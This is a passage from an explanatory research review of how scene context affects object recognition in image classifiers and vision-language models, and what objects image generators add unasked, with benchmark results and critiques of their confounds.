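CATNet, a network that Zhang and colleagues built to process the object and its surroundings separately, showed the same sensitivity to a wrong background as people did. The Bayesian account predicts such errors in any person or network that combines weak evidence from the object with evidence from the scene. Average scores in the pasting experiment were also close, at 43% for people and 44% for CATNet, but they are not directly comparable because people could type any word while CATNet chose from 55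 categories.

In *When Pigs Fly* (2022), Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues placed 36 kinds of household object in simulated apartments. They rendered each whole scene with a 3D program instead of pasting objects in, which kept the edges and lighting consistent. This also let them break different rules of context separately. In some of the 15,773 pictures, a mug floats 25 centimeters above its usual place. In others, an object is somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom, or is two to four times its normal size. Another set replaces the surroundings with gray or noise.

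People again recognized objects, especially small ones, better in their normal surroundings than without any. Bomatter and colleagues report that their new network reached human-level performance and handled the unusual scenes better than earlier models. The simulation has its own weaknesses, though. Enlarging a mug makes its size unusual but also gives the viewer more pixels to recognize it from. The networks had also been trained on photographs, so the artificial look of the scenes differed from their training images even when nothing was out of place.

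### From near to distant backgrounds

Most of these experiments sort backgrounds into those that fit the object and those that don't. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, place them on a continuous scale of fit. Their collection, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 categories. They made the backgrounds by using inpainting to remove the object from ImageNet photographs, and checked every result by eye because inpainting often left bits of the object behind. For the main experiment, they combined 260 of the backgrounds with the cut-outs to make 953,862 pictures.

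They measure what they call semantic distance with the weights of trained classifiers. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has one row of weights for each of the 1,000 categories. To score a category, the network multiplies the features it has found in the picture by the weights in that row and adds up the results. Categories with similar rows therefore get high scores from similar pictures. If *u* and *v* are the rows for two categories, their distance is

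*d* = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

This distance is 0 if the rows point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked the categories by distance from the original object. If that object was a hen, for example, other birds come early in the ranking. Because the distance is between two objects, it only indirectly reflects whether the new object belongs in the scene. A tractor may be far from a hen in the ranking but still look natural in a farmyard.

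Bersch and colleagues tested 35 networks, including CLIP, and found that average accuracy fell with distance for all of them. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 farthest categories than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

Objects and backgrounds were also tested separately. Networks scored about 12 to 16 points lower on objects against black, white or noise backgrounds than on the original photographs. Given only the background, six representative networks named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories nearest to the missing object, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. Some of the more distant answers reasonably described what remained in the image, such as "seashore" for a coast.

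The decline may be partly due to how the last layer computes scores. Features from a hen's background raise the score for "hen" and for any category with a similar row of weights. If a duck were pasted into the picture, these features would raise the score for "duck" too, but they would not do the same for an object whose category has a very different row. This only partially explains the decline, because a higher score for "hen" also makes it harder for "duck" to score highest.

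The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. For 76 of them, accuracy tended to rise with distance, and for 25 of these the trend was strong. The backgrounds where accuracy fell most with distance were mainly nature scenes, while those where it rose were more often roads, rooms and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes create narrower expectations about which objects belong there, but they haven't tested this.

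The result also depends on how distance is measured. When distance was the number of steps between two categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, accuracy first fell and then rose again. Distances based on the visual similarity of example photographs gave a similar curve, which ended about 2 points above its start. So accuracy falls with distance as classifiers represent it, but not with every kind of unrelatedness.

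This result could be circular, because eight of the ten classifiers used to build the scale were also among the 35 tested. Those eight declined by 15.4 points on average, but the 21 networks from unrelated families declined by 13.3, so the overlap can't explain much of the drop. Bersch and colleagues also built new scales from three networks that had learned their features without labels, training only a last layer on ImageNet categories. The average drop on these scales was still 8 to 12 points. The effect therefore extends beyond the original classifiers, although every scale that shows it depends on learning to separate the same categories.

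### Whether edges and sizes explain the decline

Pasting could also produce this decline if the more distant objects happened to be smaller or more roughly cut. Bersch and colleagues chose each object's position and initial scale without regard to distance. They measured 18 properties of the finished pictures, including the object's area, how far it was from the border and the complexity of its outline. None varied much with distance (the largest correlation was 0.027). Of these properties, the size of the object's box contributed most to the decline, but it accounted for less than 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

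They next adjusted for several properties at once, and for the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. The decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained in every network. Most of the reduction came from adjusting for the cut-outs. Some objects are apparently hard to recognize on any background and also tend to be far from the categories of the backgrounds, so about a third of the raw decline may not be caused by the background.

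Rough edges were the other possible cause of the decline. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, Bersch and colleagues measured the jump in brightness and color along each object's outline. Accounting for these measurements hardly changed the decline. This partly addresses the concern about a blue rim on green grass, which the control by Xiao and colleagues leaves open. But an object can still clash with a particular scene in perspective, shadow or texture, which average properties of the object and the background don't capture. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate such visual clashes from a mismatch in meaning.

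All of these controls concern the fall in accuracy from near to distant backgrounds. They do not isolate the effect of pasting itself, which lowers accuracy on near and distant backgrounds alike. Bersch and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the accuracy gap between original photographs and the nearest backgrounds to semantic distance.

### The right answer in the patches

A context error could mean that the network never recognized the object, or that it did but then gave a different answer. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second case in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. The network calculates its answer from the class token, an additional set of numbers that gathers information from the patches. Researchers can also apply the last layer to each patch to see which category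 it gives for that patch.

ViT-B/16 correctly classified 57.2% of the 75,000 pictures in this analysis. It misclassified another 14.1% even though at least 20 of the 196 patches favored the correct category. These cases, which Bersch and colleagues call "found but lost", make up about a third of the errors. In 98.7% of the "found but lost" cases, the correct category was among the network's top five, usually in second place.

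In such cases, the number of patches that favor the object keeps growing through the last layers but reaches only 54 on average, compared with 142 when the network clearly gets the answer right. The class token moves toward the correct category until the second-to-last layer and then away from it. This suggests that the network fails to combine the evidence, although Bersch and colleagues haven't shown that this failure causes the error.

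The word "found" can also mislead, because a patch that favors "hen" may be nowhere near the hen. The objects cover about a tenth of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches. If 142 patches favor the object, most of them don't show it and must have received the information from elsewhere.

To see how many of these errors could be corrected, Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that swaps the network's first and second choices if their scores are close, their categories are far apart, and the patches that favor the second choice form a tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

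However, they chose the thresholds on the same pictures, so the gain on new ones could be smaller. Four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points with the same thresholds. The rule also does not address the main reason for the decline. As backgrounds become more distant, most of the additional errors occur on pictures in which few patches favor the object.

### Replacing the object instead

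Researchers can also keep the scene and change the object. Yang, Jordan and colleagues did this with COCO photographs in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (CVPR 2026). In each photograph, they chose an object at random and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace it with an object from a randomly chosen category. The resulting dataset, COinCO, has 97,722 images.

A detector checked whether the new object was present, and the program made up to three attempts per photograph. On 1,000 pictures that people had labeled, 94% of the objects the detector accepted were present, but it missed about a third of those that had been added successfully. This filtering makes COinCO a poor test of whether networks miss objects in incongruous contexts, because if a beach background causes the detector to miss a zebra, the picture is left out.

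Three large VLMs then classified each new object by whether its location and size fitted the scene and whether it belonged with the other objects there. Their labels matched for 73,929 pictures, of which 64,879 were labelled out of context. People agreed with these labels in 95.1% of a sample of 1,000. Yang and colleagues found that newer generators, including Flux and Qwen Image, tend to be worse at producing objects that don't belong in the scene. Generators that make better-looking pictures may therefore be more likely to produce the usual combinations of object and scene.

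Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can notice that an object is out of place. They trained three copies of a small VLM, each on a large VLM's judgments about one criterion. Average accuracy on new COinCO pictures rose from 66.2% to 73.7%. On unaltered COCO photographs it rose from 63.1% to 87.2%, and for location alone from 47.6% to 91.4%. They take this as evidence that the models learned about context and not about traces of inpainting. But they count every object in an unaltered photograph as fitting its scene, so a model can score well there by labelling more objects as fitting. The smaller gain on COinCO is more informative because that test contains both objects that fit and objects that don't. They also report that judgments about context improved existing detectors of manipulated images without retraining them.

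### Combining object and context

If backgrounds sometimes mislead, one remedy is to train networks to ignore them. Janouskova and colleagues argue against this because it also throws away useful evidence. Their alternative, called RCOR, classifies the object and the whole picture separately and then chooses between the two answers:

1. A detector proposes boxes that might contain an object and gives each a score for how much it looks like one, whatever its category.
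2. A classifier names the contents of each box and reports its confidence. The program multiplies the confidence by the box's score and keeps the box with the highest product.
3. The classifier also names the whole picture. Here, the program multiplies the confidence by the highest score of any box.
4. The answer with the larger product wins.

If the chosen box also has the highest score, this amounts to comparing the two confidences. In their car and apple examples, CLIP's more confident answer was also the correct one. The simulated-household network of Bomatter and colleagues is based on a similar idea, but it learns how much weight to give the object and averages accordingly instead of choosing one answer.

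Janouskova and colleagues tried their method with two models, ConvNeXt and SigLIP2. ConvNeXt is a classifier trained on ImageNet, while SigLIP2 matches pictures with captions, as CLIP does. The table gives accuracy in percent for the whole picture, the cropped object and the two combined.

| Test photographs | ConvNeXt (whole / crop / combined) | SigLIP2 (whole / crop / combined) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 |
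| Hard ImageNet (object and background strongly linked) | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because classifiers failed on them) | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 |

The combination often scores higher than both single answers, and it falls far below the better one only on ImageNet-A with ConvNeXt. Cropping alone helps ConvNeXt a great deal on difficult photographs but lowers SigLIP2's score by 17 points on Hard ImageNet. On that set, SigLIP2 also did slightly worse with the combination than with the whole picture. Janouskova and colleagues attribute this to the detector, because results improved when they specified which category it should look for.

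Some of the gain has causes other than better handling of context. The paper acknowledges that combining two predictions usually helps a little anyway. Enlarging the object also helps, as it did with camera-trap pictures. Cropping to the center of the photograph, without a detector, raised ConvNeXt's score on ObjectNet to 37.5%, almost as high as the full method. The same crop scored 76.7% on animals with rare backgrounds. The detector made a large difference only on ImageNet-A, where the central crop scored 13.8%.

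The rule can also fail when a network assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Spawrious is a collection of artificial dog pictures in which each breed has a typical background during training and a different one in the test. A ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures scored 37.9%, and one trained on crops scored 94.3%. Combining them gave 83.0%, because the first network's wrong answers often had enough confidence to outweigh the second's answers. For mushrooms, cropping instead lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, probably in part because the habitat is real evidence of the species, but combining the two networks raised it to 48.2%.

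## Experiments on models that answer questions about images

The classifiers in the last section had to give each picture a single label. A vision-language model can answer several questions about the same picture, such as what an object is, what kind of place it comes from, and whether something else is also present. This lets researchers test separately whether a model associates an object with a scene and whether that association leads to wrong answers.

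### Inferring a scene from one object

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested the association most directly, in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*. They used photographs of eight kinds of scene (bathroom, bedroom, kitchen, living room, coast, forest, mountain and skyline) and covered everything in gray except one object. They used many of the 1,004 photographs more than once, leaving a different object visible each time, which gave 2,392 object-scene pairs. Two VLMs, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, then had to choose the scene from the list of eight.

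When shown whole photographs, LLaVA chose the right scene 96.2% of the time and InternVL 97.0%. The table gives their results when shown only the object.

| Question about the isolated object | Chance | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight scenes is it from? | 12.5% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| The same question, with any plausible scene accepted | varies | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Is the scene indoors or outdoors? | 50% | 93.8% | 85.0% |
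| Which of eight objects is it? | 12.5% | 71% | 76% |

Both models do far better than chance, so a single object is enough to suggest a scene. The fall from about 97% to between 50 and 60% may not be a weakness, because an object such as a lamp could come from a bedroom or a living room, and the picture doesn't show which. The second row allows for this by counting as correct any scene in which that kind of object appears at least once in the dataset. This is generous, because a random guess would be correct half the time for an object found in four of the eight scenes. The 85% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

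When the models had to name the object, LLaVA improved from 62% on the whole photograph to 71% on the object alone against a gray background, while InternVL fell from 91% to 76%. The same surroundings can apparently make an object harder for one model to name and easier for another.

### Frequency and specificity

Some objects reveal their scene better than others, and two measures describe the difference. The frequency of an object in a scene is P(object given scene), the share of pictures of that scene that contain the object. Its specificity is P(scene given object), the share of pictures with the object that show that scene. Suppose a collection has 400 pictures, of which 100 show kitchens. (The numbers are invented.)

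| Object | Kitchens with it (of 100) | Other scenes with it (of 300) | Frequency in kitchens | Specificity for kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 60 | 180 | 60/100 = 60% | 60/240 = 25% |
| Toaster | 20 | 5 | 20/100 = 20% | 20/25 = 80% |

Windows are common in these kitchens but say nothing about the room, since a quarter of all the pictures are kitchens anyway. Toasters are rare but almost give the room away. Bayes' rule connects the two measures:

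P(scene given object) = P(object given scene) × P(scene) / P(object)

For the toaster, this is 0.20 × 0.25 / 0.0625 = 0.80. Specificity, unlike frequency, therefore depends on how many kitchens the collection contains.

The two measures also lead to different errors, since the link from an object to a scene can be strong when the reverse link is weak. Someone who sees a toaster and guesses "kitchen" relies on specificity and will be right four times out of five, while someone who sees a kitchen and reports a toaster relies on frequency and will be right only one time in five.

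Vilas and colleagues calculated both measures from ADE20K, a larger collection of labeled scenes, and used a logistic regression to see which properties of an object predict a correct answer about the scene. Specificity had the largest effect, with an increase of one standard deviation multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 for LLaVA and 2.0 for InternVL. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.7 and 1.6 for frequency, and by 1.7 and 1.8 for the object's size in the picture. Once the regression accounted for these three properties, it made no difference whether the object was a large fixture, such as a stove, or a smaller thing usually found near one, such as a pan. Vilas and colleagues note that an earlier study found much the same pattern in people.

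For the indoor-outdoor question, size was by far the strongest predictor, and specificity either made no difference or slightly lowered the odds.

### The right scene for a misnamed object

When LLaVA misnamed the object, it still chose the right scene 41.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% when the name was right. For InternVL, the figures were 31.0% and 60.4%. The right name clearly helps, but both models can get the scene right without it. This suggests that they don't always name the object first and then recall where such things are usually found. If they did, a wrong name would normally lead to a wrong scene, because each wrong name on the list was typical of one of the other scenes. LLaVA's chosen scene could plausibly contain its chosen object in only 62% of cases (84% for InternVL).

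In a VLM of this kind, a language model processes the numbers for each patch of the picture, layer by layer, together with the words of the question. Vilas and colleagues compared the numbers for the object's patches with and without the background. The more similar they were, the more likely the model was to choose the right scene, even after allowing for the object's size. An object whose numbers change little when the background is removed seems to give the model more information about the scene.

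They then applied the step that normally picks the model's next word to individual patches, much as Bersch and colleagues read categories out of a classifier's patches. The higher the right scene word, such as "kitchen", scored in the patches, the more likely the answer was to be correct. If one picks a correctly answered picture and a wrongly answered one at random, the correctly answered one has the higher score for its scene word in 67% of cases for LLaVA and 63% for InternVL, even in the first layer. In later layers, this rises to about 80% for both. The words "indoor" and "outdoor" became informative only in later layers of InternVL, and hardly at all in LLaVA.

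These are correlations, and a clear, typical picture of a stove could produce all three: stable patches, a strong "kitchen" signal and a correct answer. To show that the model uses the signal, someone would have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

Much of the association between objects and scenes can be learned from language alone. Given only an object's name, the language models on which LLaVA and InternVL are built chose a plausible scene 79% and 94% of the time, respectively. InternVL did worse with a picture of the object (85%) than its language model did with the name.

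These answers are not context errors, because the prompt explained that the background was masked and told the model to "infer the scene category", with no option to decline. A model that answers "kitchen" for a pan on a gray background has followed the prompt. Describing a kitchen when asked what the picture shows would be an error, but Vilas and colleagues did not ask that question.

### When the association gives a wrong answer

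The association causes errors when a question has a definite answer and the scene suggests a different one. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that a VLM often identifies a person, a cup or a bottle in pictures of dining tables that have none of them. ORIC, the test by Li and colleagues that included the train in the office, covers both this error and the opposite one, in which a model misses an object that is present but unexpected. It uses yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a COCO photograph.

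To find objects that are present but unexpected, the program ranks the labeled objects in a photograph by the area they cover. It gives GPT-5 the names of the larger ones, without the picture, and asks whether one of the smaller ones is likely to be there too. If the answer is no, the program can use the smaller object in a question. To find objects that are absent but expected, the program takes a similar-looking photograph and uses CLIP to score how well the name of each absent object fits it. It uses the objects with the highest scores in questions. For one photograph, these were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

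Li and colleagues started with a small paired test using 50 questions from POPE, the older COCO test. The correct answer was yes for half of them and no for the other half. For each question, they kept the photograph and the answer but changed the object they asked about. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle" (both are there). For one of a cow in the country, they replaced "truck" with "sheep" (neither is there).

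Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of present objects that the model finds. They calculate F1 separately for "yes" and "no" and average the two, so random guessing scores about 50.

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions, same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
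| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that low-level visual difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the photographs are identical. But the questions are about different objects. The vehicle on the baseball field may be a small shape behind the fence, while the bat is in the middle of the action, and a sheep is easier to confuse with a cow than a truck is. The people who wrote the changed questions also chose them by hand.

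Scores fall much less on the full benchmark, which a program assembled. It has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and Li and colleagues tested 18 VLMs on it with four wordings of each question. Qwen3-VL-8B did best with an F1 of 79.55, followed by GPT-5 with 78.61. On POPE, the same two models scored 88.0 and 88.6 under the same conditions. The unexpected questions lowered their scores by 8 to 10 points instead of about 40. Two object detectors also lost 12 to 15 points, so the difficulty is not limited to models that answer in sentences.

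### How much the choice of questions explains

ORIC's questions are hard because Li and colleagues selected them to be hard, but they did so without using a model's answers about the pictures. Augustin and colleagues, in contrast, searched the web for pictures that fooled a particular VLM. Li and colleagues also measured the effect of their selection by asking about randomly chosen objects instead.

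| Model | Present objects found (random / unexpected) | Absent objects denied (random / expected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% / 71.9% | 96.1% / 84.5% |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% / 68.8% | 97.8% / 81.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% / 74.3% | 97.2% / 83.9% |

All three models miss 17 to 19% of the objects present even when the objects aren't selected for being unexpected. Selecting unexpected objects raises the miss rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, so the selection accounts for only a little over a third of the misses on those objects. It accounts for a larger share of hallucinations. The models hallucinate 2 to 4% of randomly chosen absent objects and 16 to 18% of absent objects that suit the scene, so three quarters or more of the hallucinations in the second group are due to the selection.

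ORIC's unexpected objects come from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so their size may lower recall as well as their context. Small objects make up 44.8% of the objects in ORIC and 27.6% in POPE, and all models do worse on small objects. As a rough estimate from the published figures, Qwen3-VL's recall on POPE would be about 86% instead of 89% if POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes. Its recall on ORIC is 75%, so size would explain about 3 of the 14 points between the two benchmarks. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 3 of 16. The estimate uses only three broad size classes, which cannot capture every difference in size, and unexpected objects may also be half hidden or cut off by the edge of the photograph.

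Absent objects have no size, but selecting them with CLIP raises a different problem. CLIP gives high scores both to objects that belong in the scene and to objects that resemble something in the picture. A model that reports a sheep may have mistaken the cow for one, a recognition error that has little to do with the meadow. Many VLMs also process images with a component trained in the same way as CLIP, so the selection may favor confusions that they share with CLIP.

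Wrong labels explain little of the drop, since Li and colleagues rejected only six of the 300 questions they checked by hand. They judged the mismatch between object and scene to be only borderline in 125 of the remaining 294, so a stricter selection might produce a larger drop.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors that the three best models made under all four wordings. They attributed the most errors to the overall scene (23 to 25 per model), followed by a particular companion object (14 to 19) and a nearly complete set, such as a table laid without a fork (8 to 11). These counts add up to 50 for each model, but Li and colleagues refer to 100 cases, so up to half of the errors may have had some other cause.

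### Changing the fit and keeping the place

Putting different objects in the same spot gives a cleaner comparison. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to replace one object in each of 1,862 COCO photographs with other objects of roughly the same real-world size. These fit the scene well, moderately or badly. For example, a piece of ham might replace a laptop in an office. They gave six small VLMs the object's coordinates and asked for its name, so that errors could not be due to failing to detect the object.

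The models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, about 50% of the replacements that fit the scene well, and about 40% of those that fit moderately or badly. They named a new laptop as easily as the original it replaced, so inpainting itself did not lower accuracy. Most of the drop therefore comes from switching to a different kind of object, perhaps one that is harder to name. Only about 10 percentage points depend on how well the new object fits the scene.

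The background nevertheless affects the models' answers. When Merlo and colleagues covered the surroundings with noise, the models got better at naming objects that fit the scene badly, and they improved more as the noise increased. Noise on the object itself had the opposite effect. At a medium level of this noise, the models still named half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements, presumably because they were now naming objects that would fit the scene. The smallest model did worse with misplaced objects even in VISIONS, a set of staged indoor photographs with no inpainting. That model gave misplaced objects more of its attention (the weight each part of the picture receives while the model writes its answer), including those it then named wrongly, so it seems to have detected that something was out of place without identifying the object.

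### Training on 600 difficult questions

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-style questions about other COCO photographs. The model writes eight answers to each question, each with its reasoning. An answer gets one point for the correct yes or no and another for the correct format. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

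Training raised F1 on ORIC from 79.55 to 82.79. About four fifths of the improvement came from fewer hallucinations. The model reported 15.3% of absent objects as present before training and 10.2% afterward, but the share of present objects it missed fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%.

This result could also come from a shortcut rather than better use of the image. In ORIC, the expected objects are always absent and the unexpected objects are always present, so a model could score well by learning the reverse of the usual association and answering "no" whenever an object suits the scene. A test in which expected and unexpected objects are equally likely to be present would guard against this.

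Results on two other tests are weak evidence against a pure trick of this kind. On 200 questions from AMBER about objects, their properties and their relations, F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5, or by roughly six questions. On 200 questions from HallusionBench about charts and optical illusions, it hardly changed (69.4 and 69.8). Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so training on 600 ordinary questions might have produced some of the same improvement.

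### Models from 2026

Newer models still make these errors, but the newer tests measure them less cleanly. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each with an object that does not belong there, and then erased something typical from a copy of each. Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 74.4%.

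In six of the ten questions about each scene, the prompt first makes a false claim, for example that the user is certain the object is not in the image. A wrong answer may therefore result from the user's claim rather than from the scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tests these two influences separately. For a picture of a table without a chair, "Is there a chair?" tests the association between tables and chairs, whereas "What color is the chair?" contains the false premise that there is one.

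Some of Wang and colleagues' questions are neutrally worded and come with an image of only the misplaced object, or of the object and its immediate neighbors. On these questions, GPT-5.2 missed 12.5% of the objects, Claude Opus 4.6 11.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 7.3%. The wider scene was not visible, so it cannot have caused these errors directly. The models must have had trouble with the objects themselves, some of which may look odd because an image generator made them.

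*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. On its 4,698 multiple-choice questions about generated pictures, the best commercial model scored about 60%, while people scored 96.04%. Checkers had removed pictures in which the relevant object was small, so small objects don't explain the gap. However, only one of the five types of picture shows things in unusual settings, such as gorillas living underwater. The others include black bananas, burning ice and cats larger than houses, and the questions also cover colors, numbers and positions. The result shows that unusual pictures are hard for VLMs and easy for people, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the setting.

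None of these tests repeats ORIC's questions, so they do not show whether the 2026 models would beat its best score.

### Whether size or reasoning helps

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of open models. The researchers looked for pairs of things that often occur together in real photographs, edited one out, and asked models about it in several ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Step by step" means the prompt told the model to reason before answering.

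| Model (billions of weights) | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 47.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72) | 55.6 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL (4) | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (32) | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (27) | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2.5 (8) | 38.6 | 33.0 |
| InternVL2.5 (26) | 48.3 | 44.8 |

With direct answers, the larger model does better in every pair, by 5 to 14 points. Wang and colleagues also found gains with size, but they were uneven. InternVL2.5's accuracy rose from 47.6% with 2 billion weights to 69.9% with 8 billion, but only to 72.8% with 78 billion. In the web search by Augustin and colleagues, size hardly mattered. Newer models are not always better either, since Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights did worse than the older Qwen3-VL with 4 billion.

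The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Some of the questions are leading, such as one that asks what the wheels of a skateboard without wheels are made of. This example concerns a missing part more than a missing companion, although *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that VLMs make mistakes about missing parts too. Every question is about something that has been erased, so a model that always answered that the thing was missing would score well.

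Reasoning lowered the scores of five of the eight models in the table and raised those of the three smallest Qwen models. A 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL trained to reason before every answer scored 60.7, while the ordinary version scored 64.5. On ORIC, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step changed its F1 from 79.55 to 78.46, a difference too small to mean much.

One possible reason is that reasoning in words gives the model another chance to follow the association. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports about five times as many hallucinations in steps where a model follows associations as in its other reasoning, and finds that hallucinations in the reasoning tend to reappear in the answer. According to *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a longer chain of reasoning is a fairly good sign of a hallucination. This does not show that length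 causes hallucinations, because a model may also write more when the picture is hard to make out.

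## Audits of what image generators add unasked

The tests so far gave a network pictures and counted its wrong answers. Researchers can also have a network produce pictures and look at what appears with the object. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to raise an image classifier's score for a category, such as "banana". This works poorly on its own, so they also required the images to share some statistics of natural photographs, such as correlation between neighboring pixels. The pictures produced for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

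The arms appear because the procedure adds anything that raises the score. If most training photographs show a dumbbell in someone's hand, pixels that look like an arm count as evidence for "dumbbell". Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. As with skis, a test on similar photographs would not reveal such a gap in the training set. They gave no count of the photographs, though. Because the procedure maximizes the score rather than producing a typical picture, arms could appear every time even if a third of the training dumbbells lay on the floor.

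For a text-to-image generator, it makes more sense to measure how often a companion object appears, and whether it appears more often than in the training photographs.

### Unrequested objects and similar errors

Unrequested objects, those that the prompt does not mention, go by several names. *CUPID* (2024), which describes a way to explore the pictures a generator makes from one prompt, uses the term "unspecified objects". Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, speak of hallucination and divide it into three types:

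- objects, as when "a horse" consistently comes with a rider;
- attributes, as when "a doctor" is always a man in a white coat;
- relations, as when "a man and a dog" always shows the man walking the dog on a leash.

The paper proposes these categories without measuring how often each occurs. Its definition of an added object is also broad, since every picture of a horse has to show something else, if only grass. One picture of a horse with a rider is a good answer to the prompt "a horse". The problem arises when a generator adds riders consistently, which only a dataset-level check can detect.

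Two other errors are easy to confuse with this one, and the same picture can show more than one, depending on the prompt.

| Prompt | Picture | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A horse | A horse with a rider | Unrequested object |
| A horse and a cart | A horse alone | Requested object left out |
| A horse without a rider | A horse with a rider | Ignored request to omit something |

The last error can have a different cause, because the prompt contains the word "rider". Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, tested eight generators on prompts that mention something that should not appear in the scene. When the prompt excluded it with a word such as "no" or "without", the three proprietary systems still drew it in at most 12% of pictures, and the five open models in 34 to 64%. Huang and colleagues wrote these prompts from templates, so the rates may differ for everyday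 requests. Claude Opus 5 judged the pictures, and its agreement with human judges was substantial (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

Huang and colleagues also replaced the word with a blank and counted how often the thing it named still appeared, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the scene. If a rider appears just as often with the blank, it comes from the association with horses, and if it appears only when the prompt contains "rider", it comes from the mention. They also found that rewriting a prompt with a language model helped mostly when the rewriter dropped the word. Someone who needs pictures of skis without people may therefore do better with "skis leaning against a wall" than with "skis without a person", at least with an open model.

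### Prompts that contradict an association

Generators can also add unrequested objects when a prompt has no "no" or "without" but describes a combination they have rarely seen. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", which often produces a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly could be in a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, and a flower doesn't fit there. For "a woman writing with a dart", the generator draws a pen. Here the image has two errors, because an unrequested object replaces a requested one.

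Huberman and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a single word can add a whole scene to the picture. They looked at attention maps, which indicate how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced both the wolf's mouth and a moon that the prompt did not mention. In the dart example, "writing" influenced the area around the hand more strongly than "dart" did.

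The other cause is that a diffusion model settles the layout and the large areas of color in its early steps. Later steps add detail but can't undo the layout. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first steps produced a night scene with a moon, which the later steps kept.

Their repair uses this order. A language model, GPT-4o, looks for the conflict in the prompt and writes up to three substitute prompts for different stages. In the wolf example, the generator starts from a prompt with a dog and a bird, which don't suggest night, and switches to the wolf and the bat once the daylight scene is in place. This is better evidence for the proposed cause than the attention maps, because changing only the early prompt changes the outcome. But the substitute must have roughly the right shape and position. When a rat replaced the bat, the early layout had nothing flying in it and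 the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings, so a repair can itself add something nobody requested.

GPT-4o also graded the pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the full prompt. The table gives the average grades multiplied by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20.

| Prompts | FLUX.1 (alone / with repair) | Stable Diffusion 3 (alone / with repair) |
|---|---|---|
| Whoops!, 500 implausible scenes | 78.9 / 85.1 | 82.6 / 85.9 |
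| The 100 most difficult of these | 44.3 / 62.1 | 55.7 / 64.4 |
| ContraBench, 40 contradictory prompts | 57.2 / 66.2 | 57.5 / 65.3 |

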